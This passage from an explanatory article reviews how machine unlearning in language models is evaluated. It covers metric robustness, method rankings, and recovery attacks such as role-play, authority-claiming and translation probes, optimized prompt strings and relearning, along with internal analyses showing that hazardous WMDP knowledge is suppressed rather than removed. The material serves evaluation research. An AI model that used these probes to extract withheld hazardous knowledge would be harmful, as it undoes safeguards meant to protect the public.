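Faithfulness isn't enough, because an unlearned model may still hold knowledge that doesn't readily appear in its outputs. Dorna and colleagues therefore checked whether a low score stays low after two changes to the model.

The first change is relearning, in which they trained the unlearned model on all 400 questions and answers for one pass. Any model would learn something from this, so they gave a retrained model the same training and compared the two:

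$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\; 1\right)$$

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the unlearned model's from 0.30 to 0.70, $R$ is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. The unlearned model's score rose twice as much after the same training, which suggests that the model still held some of the material and that the metric had failed to detect it.

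The second change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so rounding can undo a small change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and both round to 0.50, the compressed model has its old weight back. Quantization teaches the model nothing, so a knowledge score that rises afterwards is a warning sign:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{unlearned model's score before}}{\text{unlearned model's score after}},\; 1\right)$$

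(The text of *OpenUnlearning* swaps the labels for "before" and "after", which would reward a metric whose score jumped. Its description of the test fits the version here.)

Both tests used unlearned models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and had forgotten according to the metric being tested. The set of models therefore differed somewhat from metric to metric.

#### The results for ROUGE

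ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79, meaning it ranked about 710 of the 900 possible pairs of models correctly. It misranked the others partly because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. For example, "his father was an architect and his mother was a journalist" overlaps heavily with the correct "his father was a florist and his mother was a game developer", although it gets both occupations wrong.

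ROUGE scored 0.48 for relearning, meaning that unlearned models gained about twice as much as retrained ones. It scored 0.93 for quantization, meaning that ROUGE rose only about 8% after the models were quantized.

Dorna and colleagues combine these numbers with harmonic means. A metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust, but its poor faithfulness would pull down its total. For ROUGE, the two robustness scores combine to 0.64, and adding faithfulness gives 0.70.

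| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack using loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
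| Membership attack using Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength was the best of the 12 metrics. It measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word after the tester supplies the beginning. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the correct text up to that point. In both tests the model sees part of the correct answer, which may be why they find knowledge that a plain question misses.

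The worst metric was Min-K++, a membership inference attack based on a text's least likely tokens. Two other membership inference attacks separated the pools very well, with a faithfulness of 0.93, but their scores changed a lot after quantization. MUSE's privacy score also comes from a membership inference attack, and earlier work had found that a model that passed could fail after quantization.

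These rankings come from one small model and one benchmark. Nobody had trained the 30 knowledgeable models to hide their knowledge, so faithfulness measures only whether a metric detects knowledge that hasn't been hidden. Relearning comes closer to testing for hidden knowledge, and most metrics did much worse on it. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but had the second-lowest relearning score. TOFU's forget quality depends on the truth ratio, so a high forget quality is weak evidence that a model would not quickly relearn the facts.

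### Ranking eight methods

Dorna and colleagues also used the codebase to compare eight unlearning methods on a TOFU task. They gave each method 27 trials to find good settings, then combined its scores for forgetting, privacy and utility with a harmonic mean. The forgetting score rises as the model shows less knowledge on the four best metrics. The privacy score is highest when four membership attacks get the same results on the unlearned model as on a retrained one. The utility score measures the model's other knowledge and its fluency.

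UNDIAL trains a model to match its own predictions, but with less confidence in the tokens to forget. AltPO trains it to prefer plausible false answers to the true ones, and IdkDPO trains it to prefer "I don't know".

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
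| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO came first because it kept its utility and forgot roughly as much as retraining would. RMU scored only 0.01 lower but lost much more utility.

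Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last to first, and SimNPO drops to sixth. Six of the eight approximate methods also beat the retrained model, whose 0.47 in the last column follows from its forgetting and utility scores. That ranking gives too much weight to forgetting, so the version with privacy better shows how closely a method matches retraining.

Even that version may underrate some methods. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy score needs a retrained model, which a company would not have. This favoured settings that made models forget more than retraining would, which the final score then penalised. NPO, AltPO and IdkDPO might have done better with gentler settings. Dorna and colleagues say that the choice of settings can change the ranking considerably, and that researchers haven't agreed which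 metrics to use for tuning and which to keep for the final score. They released the models but left open which way of ranking is best.

### Recovering facts by changing the question

Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether models with good TOFU scores, when asked differently, still reveal the facts they were meant to forget (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026). Microsoft Research publicised the results in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on November 30, 2026.

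They used the OpenUnlearning code to compare six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the model's weights. The other two change only the input. SPUL adds a learned sequence of numbers to it, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the question.

Forget quality is a p-value, so scores for forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Gupta and colleagues conclude that forget quality drops sharply for the two input-based methods as the forget set grows. SPUL's score fell from 0.266 for two authors to about 0.001 for 20, but by the standard formula, its largest gap from the retrained model shrank from about 23 points to about 14. The two methods don't match retraining well, but these scores don't show that they get worse with larger forget sets.

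Gupta and colleagues left both methods out of the recovery test. They tested the other four on the 40 questions about two authors, trying each question in eight ways, such as rephrasing it, asking the model to play a role, claiming special authority or inviting the model to complete a text. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

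| Model | Forget quality | Probes that recovered the fact |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 72.8% to 84.3% directly after mentioning methods with a forget quality above 0.91, but the 84.3% belongs to RMU, whose forget quality was only 0.765. The range for the three methods above 0.91 is 72.8% to 75.3%. The difference in forget quality is small, because with 40 questions, a score of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of five questions and a score of 0.765 to a largest gap of six.

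The recovery rates are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that unlearning achieved little. The probes that asked almost directly succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, more often than some of the more elaborate ones, so clever prompting can't explain most of the gap between the two columns. Forget quality compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers with those of a retrained model, while the recovery test scores what the model writes, so the two measures could disagree even on plain questions.

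The automatic judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one case the model invented both parents' occupations, and the judge gave the reply 0.739. In another the reply was right, but it scored 0.190 and so didn't count. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlate with ROUGE ($r = 0.92$), but this is limited support for the judge because ROUGE measures shared wording, not whether the fact is right.

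Some of the facts are also easy to guess. One question was about the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him could probably get that right. If guessing explained most of the recoveries, the same questions should leak with every method. But the leakage scores of different methods were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.29. This is some evidence against the guessing explanation, although errors by the judge would also weaken the correlation.

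Other replies are hard to explain by guessing. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced verbatim a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. So unlearning left some of the facts in place, but the study doesn't show how many.

Translating the questions into seven languages recovered far less, with 33 of 1,116 replies counting as leaks. Here the replies were scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the replies were in those languages and the reference answers were in English, even correct replies would have shared almost no words with the reference answers, so the true rate may be higher.

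### Recovery tests that may teach the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had helped build TOFU, argue that many recovery tests are unreliable because an attack can add knowledge to a model as well as reveal what it already has.

Training on retained data is a common recovery test. In one case, an RMU model got 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions right. After training on five examples from the retain set, it got 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

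Results are harder to interpret after larger amounts of training. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. They then tested it on other questions, which they say were about different people. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model couldn't have been remembering the answers. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that help a model guess facts about one invented author from facts about the others. A tester who ran the same experiment on an unlearned model could easily mistake this guessing for recovered memory.

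Prompts can cause a similar problem. One attack automatically searches for a 100-token string that makes a model answer forbidden questions when it is placed before them. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Encoding the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions, at 2 bits each, takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. Feng and colleagues point out that the string could therefore encode all the answers it seems to recover.

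But a string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct source for the answers to the rest. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on the test questions, found a string that worked on it, and gave that string to the same model without the training. This model had not been through unlearning either, yet its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. So such a string can raise scores even when there is no unlearned knowledge to recover, though it could still have worked by helping the model use knowledge it already had.

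#### Different formats, different answers

Results also depend on how the model has to answer. With the automatically found string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but got only 26.3% right when it had to produce the answer itself. Training-based attacks showed a similar difference, especially on NPO models. Relearning also took fewer examples when they were in the same format as the data used for unlearning, so a tester who doesn't know that format may miss recoverable knowledge.

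Even the ranking of two methods can depend on how the model has to answer. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would draw out the right answer, and counted how often the additions worked. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly compared with the original model. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it.

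A study by Anthropic found the opposite pattern on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, as 新智元 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of its 23 unlearned models chose the right letter only at about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

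The letter test showed more knowledge than open answers did in one study, and may have overstated it, but understated the knowledge in the other. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats, which would expose such differences. They also recommend that testers state how much information an attack could have added and give every attack the same limit.

### A control for new learning

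A tester can separate recovery from new learning by giving the same treatment to a model that never saw the forget set. In TOFU and MUSE, the retrained model can serve as this control. In this invented example, a tester trains each model on half of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other half:

| Model | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Unlearned by method A | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
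| Unlearned by method B | 30% | 85% | 55 points |

The retrained model gained 20 points from the format and from patterns in the data. Method A's model gained about the same, so the test gives almost no evidence that it still held the facts. Method B's model gained 35 points more than the retrained model, which is hard to explain unless it still held many of them. Without the retrained model for comparison, both methods' models would seem to have recovered some of the facts.

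Dorna and colleagues' relearning test follows this principle. It teaches the unlearned model all the forgotten facts again, so a high score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the model had retained them. Comparing it with a model retrained without those facts shows whether it relearns them suspiciously fast.

The same control would help interpret the Microsoft study, which doesn't report how often the probes succeeded on a retrained model. If that figure were 20%, NPO's fall from 87.5% to 72.8% would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original and retrained models. At 60%, it would have closed about half the gap, and at 73%, all of it. The retrained model already existed, because forget quality depends on it, so the control would only have required running the probes on that model too.

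A second safeguard is to train the unlearned model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others that can't be worked out from the first group. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024, and 新智元 reports that accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Because the training didn't contain the answers, this is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than a test on the same facts. A control is still useful, as Feng and colleagues' result with Phi-1.5 shows, because facts that look unrelated may share patterns.

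WMDP has no retrained model, so the tester needs a substitute. One option is to check whether an attack raises scores only on the forgotten subjects. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every method the same relearning budget and tests both forgotten and retained subjects. If scores rise on the forgotten subjects but stay roughly flat on retained and general knowledge, that suggests the model recovered the knowledge rather than got better at answering questions in general. This doesn't fully replace a model that never saw the material, because the relearning data could teach something specific to the forgotten subject.

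#### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A tester can also examine a model's internal workings without teaching it anything through training. In several models in the Anthropic study, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers the model's first choice again. Changing about 0.01% of the neurons leaves little room to add knowledge, although the restored settings come from a model that had it.

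The researchers found two main ways in which the knowledge was hidden. In some models, including those treated with the methods that looked best on the ordinary letter test, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that disrupted later calculations. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network before later layers suppressed it.

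Two other methods, K-FADE and CUT (the method first released with WMDP), shifted the model's internal signals in one consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

These experiments change the network and show that its answers change too, which training a classifier to read facts from the network does not do. They are therefore good evidence of output suppression in the models tested. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal states and says existing methods create "an illusion of forgetting". It also proposes a training method meant to remove what a classifier could read from those states.

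### Checking the benchmark before scoring

Thaker, Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that language-model unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. In Feng and colleagues' summary of the argument, algorithms overfit to a benchmark's particular forget and retain sets, and harmless changes to the questions can greatly change the scores. This criticism differs from the one about attacks, because an ordinary user could make such changes by accident, without trying to extract anything. Dorna and colleagues accept that the criticism applies to the benchmarks in their own codebase, and call for more realistic ones.

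Problems can also arise before anyone asks the model a question. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and proposes three checks that an experiment must pass before its unlearning scores mean anything.

1. The original model must have memorised the forget set. Its accuracy there must be at least 15 points above the retrained model's, while their accuracy on the retain set differs by no more than 3 points. No forget-set question may also appear in the retain set.
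2. The scoring method must give right answers much higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The training code must do what the researchers intended.

Each check revealed a problem. On MLLMU-Bench, which uses invented people, the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget-set questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. That left a range of 12.7 points in which to compare unlearning methods, and with 100 questions, sampling error could account for much of any difference between them. The benchmark failed the check because this range is below the 15-point minimum. That minimum is a choice, and the benchmark would have passed at 12, but the narrow range would still make methods hard to compare.

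MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the answer options in a different order. If a tester splits a sample of 1,000 rows at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appear in the retain set. The unlearning method then has to remove questions that training on the retain set reinforces.

Khan and colleagues also tested a lenient scoring rule, which accepts a reply if the right letter appears anywhere in it. Without the options in the prompt, an untrained model's replies contained the right letter 87% of the time and a wrong one 84% of the time, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It also cut the apparent memorisation gap on MMBench from 18 points to 4, so a researcher using it would conclude that the model had never learned the material.

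To test the third check, they put errors into working code. The correct version raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on other questions. Training for only one pass reduced this gap to 2 points, and applying the loss to the question as well as the answer reduced it to −4. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

#### What remained after the checks

Five combinations of model and dataset passed, and Khan and colleagues used them to produce 234 unlearned models with six methods and three learning rates. The learning rate could reverse the meaning of a low forget-set score. For one model, LLaVA, at the lowest learning rate, lower accuracy on the forget set generally meant a closer match to retraining, but at the highest rate it meant a worse match, because the methods that lowered accuracy most had overshot and damaged everything else.

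Of the 170 models that stayed useful, 78% moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 94% moved further from it in their internal activations. As with similar findings on image classifiers, this change in activations may have little to do with the forgotten data.

In their final test, Khan and colleagues checked for knowledge directly and included a control. They trained more models with the answer options shuffled, so that the models couldn't rely on the position of the right answer. They then made the models unlearn some of the questions and asked those questions again with the options reordered. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models could still answer 25% of the questions they had apparently forgotten, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Guessing and general knowledge should help both kinds of model, so the 19-point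 difference is reasonable evidence that some of the deleted material was still there.
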